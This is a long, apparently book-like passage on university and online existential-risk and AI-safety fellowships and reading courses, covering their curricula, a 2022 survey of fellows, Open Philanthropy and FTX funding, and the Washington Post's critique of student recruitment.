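The three fellowships had 78 places between them in 2022. Online reading courses could take many more people for much less money. The largest grew out of a Cambridge group that met weekly to discuss a paper on AI safety. Some members knew a great deal about machine learning and others almost nothing, so newcomers felt lost and often didn't come back, while the experts learned little. In November 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan of the student group EA Cambridge and offered to put together a curriculum.

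The format followed the introductory fellowship that effective altruism groups already ran. EA Cambridge first tried it in early 2021 with ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world, partly to train them to lead later discussions. For the summer round it expected about 50 applications, got more than 250, and accepted 168 people. About 120 of them attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. According to BlueDot Impact, which the course's team later formed, the team received 450 applications in early 2022 and made 342 offers. The acceptance rate was about 76%, compared with CERI's 4%.

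Each week, participants spent about two hours on set readings and then met online for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. The organisers put people with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety in the same group, which dealt with the main fault of the old discussion group. A facilitator who knew the subject used a guide with suggested questions to lead each discussion. Facilitators earned $1,000 for two to three hours of work a week over eight weeks, about the same hourly rate as CERI's mentors.

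*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) set out the readings for the 2022 round. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Beginners could start with a lecture on machine learning. The first week then covered what AGI means and when it might arrive. The second covered two ways a system could end up with the wrong aims. Its designers may reward the wrong behaviour, because it is hard to specify exactly what they want. Or they may reward the right behaviour, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training. The third week covered how such a system could cause a catastrophe.

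Participants spent the next three weeks on possible solutions. One was to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Another was to split a task too big for a person to check, such as summarising a book, into parts small enough to check. Participants also read about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The seventh week covered AI governance, and about a month later participants presented their own projects.

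One former participant objected that the required readings for the second week assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had once assumed this too, and realized it wasn't logically necessary only after reading an essay by Ngo in the earlier version of the course. Ngo agreed the question was important and changed one of the readings. Most readers in a course like this are new to the subject, so they may not notice an assumption that the whole reading list shares.

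In the course's summer 2021 round, few participants did the written exercises, since facilitators didn't ask about them, and many wanted more time or help with their projects. BlueDot Impact later criticised the 2022 version because the organisers did not know whether people were doing the reading, often did not know who had attended, and had to recruit some facilitators at the last minute. Assessing applications took two team members two weeks, and logistics took one team member a further three months of full-time work. The course was openly a way to recruit people, since the organisers wanted to motivate participants to work on alignment as well as teach them about it.

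CERI used much the same format for a broader subject. Its *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022) describes eight weeks of reading and 90-minute discussions. CERI first ran the course in early 2022, with a curriculum mainly by Callum McDougall. The course began with the argument of Ord's *The Precipice* and moved on to natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change. Humans have survived natural hazards for so long that the risk in any one century must be small, but they have no such record with dangers they created only recently.

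Engineered pandemics and AI had a week each. The pandemic week also introduced the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of several laboratories can publish a dangerous result, the laboratory that most underestimates the danger will decide for everyone, and the more laboratories there are, the more likely one of them is to make that mistake. Later weeks covered permanent dystopias, risks that nobody has thought of yet, and forecasting.

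CERI avoided presenting the course as part of effective altruism, hoping to reach people whom that label would not attract. In the first week, participants read a paper that attacked the "techno-utopian" approach of books like *The Precipice*, and in the seventh they returned to alternatives. CERI still thought the readings leaned too heavily on Ord and Bostrom, and it asked for suggestions, including material on climate change as an existential risk. The course was therefore more open to disagreement than a typical effective altruism group's, but it still steered participants towards working in the field, and its last week was about how they could apply what they had learned to their careers.

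### Other universities

By the end of 2022, people were confusing CERI with SERI, CHERI and BERI, which was one reason ERA dropped "CERI" from the fellowship's title. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, was a different kind of organisation. It gave university projects, including SERI, administrative help and a way to pay for things that universities tend not to fund.

Harvard and MIT copied the reading course instead of the fellowship. HAIST and MAIA's *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how about 15 students who met weekly to read papers grew into two large organisations in three months of 2022. Their introductory course, adapted from the Cambridge one, drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 in 13 groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisations wrote the update. MIT AI Alignment still runs the course, and its *AI Safety Fundamentals*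 (2026) offers eight weekly meetings with no work in between, so participants no longer have to spend two hours reading beforehand.

Princeton adopted the other half of Stanford's model, the class. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $27,555 for Calvin Baker and Princeton professor Adam Elga to develop an undergraduate seminar on longtermism and existential risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development*. The idea came partly from the foundation, which had invited applications to develop courses on subjects relevant to its grants.

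## What fellows reported in the joint survey of summer 2022

SERI, CHERI and CERI ran similar programmes in the same summer, so their organisers could ask all 78 fellows the same questions. The idea came from a conversation with CHERI's founder at an effective altruism conference in London. L Rudolf L, who took up the idea, had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but did not run the fellowship day to day. The results appeared on the EA Forum on 26 September 2022, according to the forum's *Existential risk alliance* page, about two weeks after CERI's fellows finished.

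Each initiative also surveyed its own fellows, and Open Philanthropy assessed them when they applied for money. The joint survey had the narrower purpose of recording what fellows thought of the programme and of themselves. The organisers did not ask mentors whether fellows had improved.

### Three questionnaires and a lot of missing answers

The survey consisted of three questionnaires, at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one, 50 answered the last and only 20 answered all three, even though the programmes set aside time for them and sent reminders.

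The organisers wanted candid answers, and in such small groups a fellow's programme, subject and gender were often enough to identify them. Each fellow therefore made up an anonymous identifier to use on every questionnaire, either by scrambling some personal details or by choosing a random number. Some could not give the same identifier each time, and the survey lost another four sets of answers because of two clashes between identifiers. Only the last questionnaire included questions about programme, subject and gender, so anyone who skipped it could not be assigned to a programme. L Rudolf L could match 29 of the 50 final questionnaires to a middle one and 25 to a first one.

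Findings about how individual fellows changed over the summer therefore come from at most 25 people, about a third of the total. Larger surveys have followed up a much larger share of people over longer periods. Russell (2007) had answers from about 4,500 undergraduates who had done research in programmes funded by the US National Science Foundation, and about 3,300 of them answered again two years later. Some of the joint survey's losses were due to anonymity, though, rather than to fellows losing interest.

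Women made up between 14% and 30% of the fellows who answered, depending on the programme. SERI seemed to have the smallest share and CERI the largest, and the gap between men and women was widest in technical AI safety. Women enjoyed the summer as much as men did, felt as much a part of the group and could ask as many other fellows for career help. This suggests that the problem was in who applied or got in, not in how the programmes treated women, although there were too few women for much confidence. The balance soon improved at Cambridge. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) reports that 13 of the 31 fellows ERA chose the following year were women.

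### What they would have done instead

At the start, fellows described in their own words what they would have done without a place in the fellowship. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to effective altruism or existential risk, independent research or study, nothing related to a career, and an effective altruism job working on another problem. Several who would have done independent research mentioned grants funded by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

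For many fellows, the fellowship changed what they did that summer, whatever its effect on the rest of their lives. Those who would otherwise have gone on holiday or taken an unrelated internship spent eight or ten weeks on existential risk, and any research they finished probably would not have been done without the fellowship. It made less difference to those who already had a project and a possible grant, who gained a mentor and colleagues.

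These answers are also more believable than they would have been on an application form, because the fellows in the joint survey already had their places and answered anonymously. In 2023 ERA considered asking applicants about their alternatives, since giving places to people without good ones might increase its counterfactual impact. OscarD explained that ERA decided against it because applicants would have had a reason to make their other options sound worse. The surveyed fellows could still be wrong about what they would otherwise have done that summer.

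Most of the careers the fellows were considering were in research. Many planned a PhD, while others had not settled on a field. Technical work on AI alignment was the next most common, followed by community-building (organising and recruiting for effective altruism or for work on existential risk). SERI's fellows tended to have more specific plans than the others. The last questionnaire did not repeat the question, so the survey does not show how many of these plans changed. L Rudolf L came to think this omission was a mistake.

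### Commitment before and after

The most important question for judging recruitment was how likely fellows thought they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Their average estimate was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise.

CHERI's fellows were less committed than those at SERI and CERI, by about one standard deviation, and their estimates changed more. Four of them gave a much lower probability at the end than at the start, but the largest increase was also at CHERI. L Rudolf L suggested that CHERI might have had too few applicants to fill its places with committed people. Naomi Nederlof replied that this was possible, but that CHERI had also chosen some fellows because they knew less about the subject.

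The programmes seem to have selected people who were already committed and persuaded almost nobody else. L Rudolf L similarly concluded that the programmes did not generally change fellows' commitment much, with CHERI as a possible exception.

Judging by ordinary student research, one should expect the average to barely move over a summer. Linn, Palmer and colleagues (2015), in *Undergraduate research experiences*, reviewed 60 studies of undergraduates doing scientific research. They complained that programmes often select students who already intend to stay in science and then mainly document that they stay. The *Survey of Undergraduate Research Experiences (SURE)* covered 1,135 students at 41 American universities and colleges, most of them just after a summer of research in 2003. Of these, 56.5% had not changed their plans for postgraduate study, and another 27% felt that the summer had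 confirmed a plan they were considering. Only 3.5% had turned towards postgraduate study, slightly fewer than the 4.5% who had turned away from it.

The fellowships may still have changed some fellows' minds. An average that starts at 0.8 cannot rise by more than 0.2, and a careful person might hesitate to go above 0.9 for a career that has not begun. CHERI's fellows partly test this explanation because they started lower and had more room to rise. If the ceiling were all that held the other fellows' estimates back, CHERI's should mostly have gone up, but they went both ways. However, the comparison involves so few people that two or three different answers could have reversed the result.

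A small change in the average can also result from large changes in a few fellows. If the summer had moved two of the 25 matched fellows from 0.5 to 0.9 and left the rest unchanged, the average would have risen by about 0.03, too little to distinguish from chance in a group this small. Yet two extra people in a field with few researchers might be worth the cost of a programme. One fellow who lost interest could also cancel most of one such gain in the average.

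The missing answers weaken the obvious interpretation less than they might seem to. A fellow who became disillusioned in July had less reason to fill in a long form in September than one who had just decided to devote a career to the subject. The people who answered at the end were therefore probably more enthusiastic than the group as a whole, and the true average may even have fallen. The opposite is possible if the fellows most absorbed in their projects ignored the reminders, but it seems less likely.

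Errors in how fellows judged themselves are harder to allow for. They had recently won places partly by explaining how much they cared about existential risk, which may have led them to overestimate their commitment at the start. If so, a real increase over the summer could have looked like no change. The question also combined wanting this work with being able to get it, so a fellow who finished more determined but also more aware of how few jobs there were could have given the same number both times.

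Perhaps the most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody knows how the estimates of similar students would have changed over a summer at a bank. If they would have dropped to 0.6, keeping fellows at 0.8 was a considerable achievement, but it would have appeared in the survey as no effect. Studies of undergraduate research have the same problem. Linn and colleagues describe surveys in which students who did research were 14 to 17% more likely than others to persist in science, but point out that students may do research because they already want to persist.

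A lower estimate can be a success if the aim is to test fit. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a summer fellowship for about eleven people in 2019. One of its directors thought that helping a fellow decide to turn down a job at an effective altruism organisation was among the fellowship's most valuable results.

On balance, the survey suggests that the fellowships mostly selected people who were already committed rather than converting new ones. A large average effect on commitment is unlikely, at least among fellows who answered, but the survey does not rule out that the fellowships converted a few people or kept others from drifting away.

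### Which risk came first

Fellows also listed what they thought were the greatest existential risks, at the start and at the end. AI was the clear leader both times, while climate change fell over the summer. When L Rudolf L scored the full lists, giving one point for a risk in first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, the pattern was the same but weaker.

Some of this movement may have come from different people answering the two questionnaires. If it was real, fellows changed their minds about which risks worried them, but not about whether to work on existential risk. A student who arrived worried about the climate and left worried about AI could have given a 0.8 probability of working on existential risk both times. That change would not have shown up in the answers about careers, even though it might affect which PhD or job the student applied for.

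### Chicago's newcomers

Chicago's results are more useful for judging whether fellowships convert newcomers, because about two-thirds of its fellows that summer were new to effective altruism and existential risk. Its organiser heard about the joint survey after the fellowship had started, so Chicago kept its own survey form. The organiser described the results in a comment on the joint survey.

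Fellows who had not previously known about existential risk became much more familiar with the subject and considered work on it much more important. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics in future, which they had not written when asked the same question earlier.

The organiser gave no figures for any of this. Familiarity would rise after twelve weeks on almost any subject, so that result means little. The change in stated intentions is more interesting, but "related topics" is a much looser commitment than five years in a job, and fellows wrote it on the programme's own form. But the contrast with the joint survey is large, most likely because Chicago had admitted people whose minds it could change, while CERI had probably filled most of its places with people who were already persuaded.

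This matters for judging the programmes. Suppose one programme has 20 fellows who all put their chance of a career in the field at 0.8 both before and after, and another has 20 newcomers who go from 0.1 to 0.4. If those estimates are accurate, 16 people from the first programme will have careers in the field and only eight from the second. But the second programme will have caused six of those careers, and the first none. If the aim was recruitment, the second programme did better, even though a count of former fellows in relevant jobs would favour the first.

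A fellowship may not need a whole summer to produce the kind of change seen at Chicago. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative's successor, ERA, opened its 2023 fellowship with a two-day workshop on the field's main ideas and methods. Fellows with little experience seemed to benefit most, and ERA's organisers thought the workshop brought them up to the level of the others quite quickly. If a few days of talks can do that, the case for much of the remaining summer depends on other benefits, such as the research or the contacts.

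Not every newcomer ends up with a firm plan. Charlie, a 2023 fellow, had helped to lead a student effective altruism group but had done little concentrated work on existential risk. He spent the fellowship studying whether protests could slow down AI, given their effect on genetically modified crops. ERA, the successor to the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, later published profiles of him and five other former fellows, warning that the six were not a representative sample. In his profile, Charlie was unsure whether he would stay in the area for the long term but found it a much more viable route than before.

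### Learning research without feeling more comfortable with it

Fellows rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel taking on a significant research project, and the average was effectively the same at the end of the summer as at the start. A significant project meant at least a year's work, as in a research master's degree or a PhD, with a mentor available but with the fellow expected to produce many of the ideas.

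"Learning to do research" was among the things fellows valued most. On average, they rated the programme's effect on their research skills at 5.7, where 5 was the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. A commenter on the results asked how fellows could have learned to do research without becoming more comfortable doing it.

The average changed little, partly because many fellows became slightly more comfortable and a few became much less so, which roughly cancelled out. Many others had started out very comfortable and had little room to improve. L Rudolf L thought some had perhaps had a "rude awakening" and worried that struggling fellows might lose motivation or burn out.

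This would not be surprising, because Linn and colleagues found that many students expect research to resemble laboratory exercises in class, with a procedure to follow and a result at the end, and are unprepared for how often it fails. A fellow quoted in UChicago XLab's advertisement for 2024 described the research as more intensive and more independent than anything they had done before. Someone who discovers this in August may be better at research than they were in June, but they also have a more accurate idea of what a year of it would be like.

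Psychologists call this kind of change "response shift". People who know little about a skill may rate themselves too highly, then judge themselves by a stricter standard as they learn more, so their ratings can fail to show a real improvement. Researchers can look for this by asking people at the end how good they now think they were at the beginning. Schiekirka, Anders and Raupach (2014), in *Assessment of two different types of bias*, did this with 83 medical students in Germany, who rated themselves on 33 learning objectives before and after a six-week course on the heart and lungs. On 26 of the 33, the students rated their starting level lower after the course than they had at the time.

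The effect was small, however, averaging about 0.18 of a standard deviation. A shift of that size among the fellows could hide a modest improvement but not a large one. The medical students were rating specific knowledge, such as whether they knew the five main risk factors for coronary artery disease. "Comfort" with a year-long project is much vaguer, so the fellows' standards may have shifted further. The joint survey did not include the retrospective question that could have tested this.

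The other possibility is that fellows learned less than they thought. People who work hard on something tend to overestimate what they got out of it, and they also expect a course to have taught them something. Schiekirka and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which students reported considerable improvement after an ineffective course. L Rudolf L accepted that fellows might have wanted to believe they had improved.

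The rating of 5.7 is weak evidence against this. Some fellows had probably never done an academic internship and had to imagine one. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so fellows who were unsure how to compare the two and chose numbers near the middle would have produced almost the same average. Even if the rating was right, it only shows that the fellowships were comparable to academic internships, which may not teach much in so short a time. In the review by Linn and colleagues, the few studies that directly measured students' understanding of science found little or no gain after a year of research.

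Fellows also rated their comfort with an "entrepreneurial" project, such as starting a charity or running a large conference. The organisers included this as a control because the fellowships did not aim to teach entrepreneurship. In all three programmes, comfort with entrepreneurial projects rose more than comfort with research. Fellows started lower on entrepreneurship and so had more room to rise, but the result makes it hard to conclude that the programmes had any special effect on confidence in research. Perhaps young people become slightly more confident about most things over a summer away from university.

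These findings can all be true. A fellow could consider learning to do research one of the best parts of the summer even if the gain was small, and a small gain might not make them keener to start a PhD. The survey cannot establish how much fellows learned, because every measure was the fellow's own opinion. In the discussion of the results, L Rudolf L and the commenter agreed that asking mentors would be the easiest improvement.

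ERA's fellows in 2023 similarly rated their gain in knowledge (8.4 out of 10) above their gain in research skills (7.1). Many noticed a lack of training in the specific methods their projects needed, and the organisers admitted that their attempts to provide it had been rather unsuccessful. A project on the theory of AI agents and one on treaties have few methods in common, so a general workshop would not have helped much with either.

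### Mentors, other fellows and remote work

Mentors were the programmes' main way of teaching research. Almost every fellow found their mentor friendly, but the usefulness ratings had two peaks, possibly because some fellows had good mentors and others had mentors who helped only a little. The lowest point on the scale was labelled "not very useful" rather than "useless", so some low scores may reflect only mild disappointment. Fellows who gave their mentor full marks for both friendliness and usefulness were disproportionately from SERI and CERI, and CHERI's average was slightly lower.

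The programmes also differed in who came up with the projects. Almost every SERI fellow claimed less than half the credit for their project idea, while most CERI fellows claimed more than half. CERI fellows therefore got more practice at choosing a question, which is part of what makes independent research difficult, but they were also less protected from choosing a bad one.

Fellows most often ticked networking, learning research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs as the most valuable parts of the programme. Few thought that it had made them more attractive to industry. Location mattered a great deal for networking. On average, fully remote fellows finished with four other fellows they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with about ten for those who had spent some or all of the summer together. Remote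 fellows expected to stay in touch with two people, and the others with about five. Remote fellows also felt much less part of a group.

CHERI had wanted to know whether a short time together was enough, and the results suggested it could be. Fellows who met for only part of the summer had about as many contacts and as strong a sense of belonging as those who lived and worked in the same place throughout. Fellows who were together full-time still enjoyed the summer more. CERI's fellows rated theirs about a point higher than the others did, with ratings generally between 8 and 9.

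These comparisons may partly reflect differences between programmes, because most programmes mainly used one format. Nearly all the fully in-person fellows outside SERI were at CERI, which gave them free meals and rooms in a Cambridge college, and nearly all the partly in-person ones were at CHERI. Only SERI had many fellows in both formats. But the difference in contacts between remote fellows and everyone else is large and unsurprising, so it is probably real.

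High enjoyment is a poor guide to whether a programme worked. One CERI fellow gave the lowest possible score for improvement in research skills but rated the summer 7 out of 10 for enjoyment. The same fellow claimed to have lost 200 hours to organisational problems, which would be half of a ten-week summer, though L Rudolf L suspected that some people had misunderstood that question. Ten of the eleven fellows in the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2019 programme rated it 9 or 10 out of 10 compared with what they would otherwise have done, but the director who reported this doubted that such impressions were a valid measure of the programme's worth.

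A few fellows had worked in teams, and none of them thought they would have got more done or had more fun alone. Many who had worked alone would have liked a team. All but two fellows were happy with their pay, and many thought it more than enough.

The survey did not establish how much of the value came from contacts. If a fellow ticked four boxes, each counted as a quarter of a vote, whether the fellow thought they mattered equally or one mattered far more than the rest. A commenter suggested asking next time what percentage of the value came from each part. If most of it came from meeting people, several short retreats might provide that value to many more students than one summer of research, though organisers would give up whatever the fellows would have written.

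## Who paid, and the dispute over recruiting students

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its first grant to any of these programmes came in December 2019, before SERI had a name. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes a $250,000 grant for Luby and Edwards to add student research and a speaker series to their teaching. By the end of 2025, Open Philanthropy had given the four initiatives and their successors at least $9.8 million.

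The table rounds each year's grants to the nearest thousand dollars and uses revised amounts where the foundation later changed them.

| Year | Stanford (SERI) | Cambridge (CERI, ERA) | Chicago (XLab) | Switzerland (CHERI, Pivotal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $250,000 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | $1,710,000 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $400,000 | $510,000 | $207,000 | – |
| 2023 | $630,000 | $854,000 | $285,000 | $287,000 |
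| 2024 | – | $768,000 | $302,000 | $866,000 |
| 2025 | – | $2,344,000 | $381,000 | – |
| Total | $2,990,000 | $4,475,000 | $1,175,000 | $1,153,000 |

Half of Stanford's total came from a $1.5 million grant for education that Open Philanthropy gave SERI in January 2021, three months before SERI's first big conference. Open Philanthropy gave another $630,000 for general support in 2023. The summer fellowships had separate grants, including $210,000 from Open Philanthropy for stipends in 2021. At the previous summer's rate of $7,500, that would have covered only 28 people. About 70 took part, so SERI must have paid some of them less or found money elsewhere.

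The next year's grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, was $400,000, or about $12,000 for each of SERI's 33 fellows. CERI's Open Philanthropy grant that March came to about $21,000 for each of its 24 fellows, probably because CERI housed and fed everyone, while SERI housed only the twelve fellows who came in person.

The Cambridge figures are the least certain. According to the EA Forum, CERI's total was nearly $750,000 by July 2022, about $240,000 more than the March grant, and ERA's was about $1.75 million by December 2023. Some grants also shrank after the foundation announced them. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, listed ERA's 2024 grant as £809,000 in its entry for the Existential Risk Alliance, but Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* gives a revised figure of £611,738,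 about a quarter less. A smaller grant for CERI's student group fell from about $50,000 to $31,000, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Student Group Expenses*. Perhaps both organisations spent less than they had planned.

ERA received more in 2025 than in all the previous years in the table. Open Philanthropy's *ERA — AI Fellowships (2025)* describes £1,876,458 for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. Pivotal's funding also jumped. Open Philanthropy gave CHERI $286,500 in May 2023, and Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* records about three times as much in November 2024. Chicago's funding grew more slowly, from $207,000 over 18 months to the $301,800 in Open Philanthropy's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2024)* and $380,800 in 2025.

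These totals exclude MATS, the AI alignment programme that began inside SERI. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 to start it in November 2021 and about $1 million for the second cohort the following April. For the third cohort, it gave $2,047,268 through one charity, $1,538,000 through another and $457,380 for a London extension, in total about twenty times what it gave for the first.

The MATS grants total about $5.2 million, which is about as much as all four initiatives received from Open Philanthropy up to the end of 2023, and about three-quarters more than the rest of SERI received in the grants listed here. Open Philanthropy classified the MATS grants under risks from advanced AI, but most of the later fellowship grants under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risk.

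### Why the money went through Berkeley

Much of the money for SERI's programmes went to a public charity outside Stanford. The summer fellowship grants of 2021 and 2022 and most of the MATS money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch founded in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In a later grant, Open Philanthropy described BERI's free services to university groups as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

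SERI's fellowship needed a lot of this kind of help. It paid students from other universities and countries, and one summer it ran from a rented office in Berkeley. Stanford could perhaps have arranged all of that, but probably not fast enough for a student team planning a programme for June.

In January 2022 BERI asked 58 people at its 14 university collaborations how much its help had mattered. The 28 who answered said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened anyway but more slowly or with more work. These answers probably overstate BERI's importance, because the service was free and BERI had mostly chosen people it had helped recently. Even so, most projects seem to have been able to go ahead without it. By 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups.

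The arrangement makes the money harder to trace. A search for grants to Stanford would miss $610,000 for summer fellowships and all the money for MATS. Part of the MATS money went through AI Safety Support, a charity that coaches and trains researchers, and Conjecture, an AI company. Chicago used a similar arrangement in 2025, when Open Philanthropy split its support between the university and BERI, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. In Cambridge, Rethink Priorities played a similar role as ERA's fiscal sponsor.

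### Smaller funders

By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given SERI $125,000 and Effective Altruism Funds had given it $60,000, according to the EA Forum's entry on SERI. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists another $333,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2021, though the site has flagged the entry for checking. If these gifts are all separate, Open Philanthropy had provided about four-fifths of SERI's known funding by mid-2022, excluding money for MATS. The Long-Term Future Fund also gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, according to Bergal's *April 2023* (2023), and Tallinn has given it $639,000 for general support.

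The smaller backers were not fully independent of one another, because Tallinn's money could pay for grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and free services from BERI as well as his own gifts. The fund, which organises applications and evaluations to help donors choose what to support, started in 2019 with about $2 million that BERI had received from Tallinn. By July 2022, Tallinn had given BERI more than $7 million, over twice as much as Open Philanthropy had.

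Chicago is the main exception to Open Philanthropy's dominance. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute granted $380,000 for XLab, while Open Philanthropy gave it $285,000.

### Whether FTX paid for any of it

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second very large funder. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, opened its Future Fund in February. By that summer the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. A copy of its public list, *ftx grants*, has 112 entries, none of them to SERI, CERI, CHERI, MATS or the Chicago fellowship. The list covers fewer than half of the fund's grants, so it may omit a small payment to one of these programs, but it would be surprising if it omitted a grant large enough to run a fellowship.

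The closest entries are for organisations connected to the programmes. BERI received $100,000 to hire a second operations employee, AI Safety Support received $200,000, and effective altruists in Zurich received $52,000 for a year's office rent. The fund did pay for other work with students. It gave $490,000 for a nine-week course on machine learning safety for up to 100 students, $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme for secondary school pupils, and $13.94 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose activities include supporting student groups.

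FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Reuters (2023) reported that Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge doctoral student, had to abandon research in the philosophy of computer science when the FTX money fell through. The student fellowships had no reported crisis of this kind. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy agreed to fund ERA's next summer fellowship (Open Philanthropy, *Existential Risks Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship*).

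FTX's collapse affected the fellowships mostly by removing other sources of funding. Several fellows in the 2022 survey had considered doing independent research on an FTX grant if they did not win a place. A year later, someone in that position had fewer funders to ask, so a fellowship may have made more difference to them. Organisers also had fewer funders to turn to if Open Philanthropy refused.

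### The Washington Post investigation

In July 2023 the Washington Post published an investigation by Nitasha Tiku that looked mainly at Stanford. The Anchorage Daily News also ran it, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku's main charge was that rich technology donors were recruiting "an army of elite college students" to put rogue AI ahead of other dangers. She wrote that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline for this, and that its new fellowship for student organisers could pay up to $80,000 a year. The fellowship could also cover as much as $100,000 of a group's expenses and give the organiser $14,500 towards health insurance. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half.

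Some critics in the article thought the movement unscientific, or closer to a religion than to research. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, said, "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already does, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, and drowns out calls to fix them. The investor Marc Andreessen disliked the same talk because he thought it would slow the technology down.

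The best evidence for the charge of recruiting came from a student, Gabriel Mukobi, who announced the student group Stanford AI Alignment in 2022 with a drawing of a tree. The soil was a broad group of students and the roots were the most promising of them, whom the group would "funnel" up the trunk. To protect its reputation, the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Mukobi's email inviting students to a seminar for course credit offered free bubble tea and did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by the time of the article.

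The line about professors is probably the article's most damaging. AI professors are the people on campus best placed to notice a weak argument about AI, and a group that approaches only students goes without that check. A more charitable reading is that a new group with little time gains more from interested students than from sceptical academics. The criticism also fits SERI itself less well, because two professors directed it and disagreed openly about how serious the danger from AI was. Tiku described SERI as supporting student research in AI safety but left out its projects on pandemics, nuclear war and climate.

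Leaving effective altruism out of the email is harder to judge. CERI had also kept the label off its introductory course, which is an ordinary way to advertise. But a student deciding how much to trust a reading list might reasonably want to know who wrote it and who was paying.

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, gave Tiku a less conspiratorial explanation, saying the movement spread through social structures built around swapping ideas. Grants, travel, shared offices and early leadership roles create a close group of friends. This fits the 2022 survey, in which contacts were among the things fellows valued most. Such friendships can keep people in an important field, but they also make it more awkward to decide that the field is mistaken.

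Mukobi told Tiku that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. The Global Challenges Project, which runs free three-day workshops on existential risk for students, told visitors to its website that they were right to be sceptical.

### Open Philanthropy's reply

The foundation answered some of Tiku's questions before publication. Afterwards, one of its employees replied at more length in the comments on Lizka's EA Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*.

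The employee accepted that nearly half a billion dollars had been spent on AI over eight years, if work on effective altruism and existential risk counts as partly about AI, but said that under 5% of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. Tiku's number was correct because she had included think tanks, prizes and research funding in the pipeline, but a reader could easily think that most of the money went to students. Five per cent of half a billion is still $25 million, a great deal for student activities. It is unclear whether the employee counted the summer fellowships, one of which, MATS, would alone have used up a fifth of that $25 million.

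The $80,000 was a prorated maximum. A student could receive it only by taking a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most organisers received much less. Nearly all groups also had budgets far below $100,000. The employee gave one organiser's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for services such as Zoom and $3,000 for a retreat, a total of $7,500 and less than a tenth of the $100,000 maximum. The reply seems right about typical pay and budgets, though the article had presented both figures as upper limits, using the phrases "as much as" and "up to".

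The disagreement about present harms was more fundamental. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, had told Tiku that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response and has the same root as the larger danger, because in both cases an AI system does not behave as its programmers intended. He compared the work with pandemic preparedness, which people had also thought theoretical until COVID-19. The employee added that, with climate change, nobody thinks worrying about a large rise in sea level distracts from today's storms.

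The shared-root argument works for some harms and not others. A lender may not want its software to turn down black applicants, so better control over the system would help. A company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them does so deliberately, and progress on alignment won't stop it. The climate comparison has a similar weakness. Cutting emissions reduces both storms and sea level rise, whereas a rule against biased lending does little about a superintelligent system, and the two problems may well compete for a legislator's time. Neither Gebru's remark nor the foundation's reply included evidence on whether they do.

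Other forum readers were divided. One thought the article was acceptable and even fairly supportive. Another objected to its calling the risk from AI "purely hypothetical", since anything else that might wipe out humanity is hypothetical too. The article had also mentioned family ties between Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, and the AI company Anthropic when discussing one of his blog posts. The second reader thought this unfair because Karnofsky had written the post before those ties existed.

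Open Philanthropy did not deny that it was recruiting. When it funded CERI's 2022 summer of research, it said it had sought "outreach projects" to enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. The employee who answered Tiku hoped that today's students would become tomorrow's researchers, governance experts and advocates. The dispute is therefore over whether recruiting students this way is wrong, not whether it happened. Banks and consultancies also recruit students, and pay them more, but banks do not usually run for-credit seminars on why banking is the most important thing a student could do.

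### Paying student organisers

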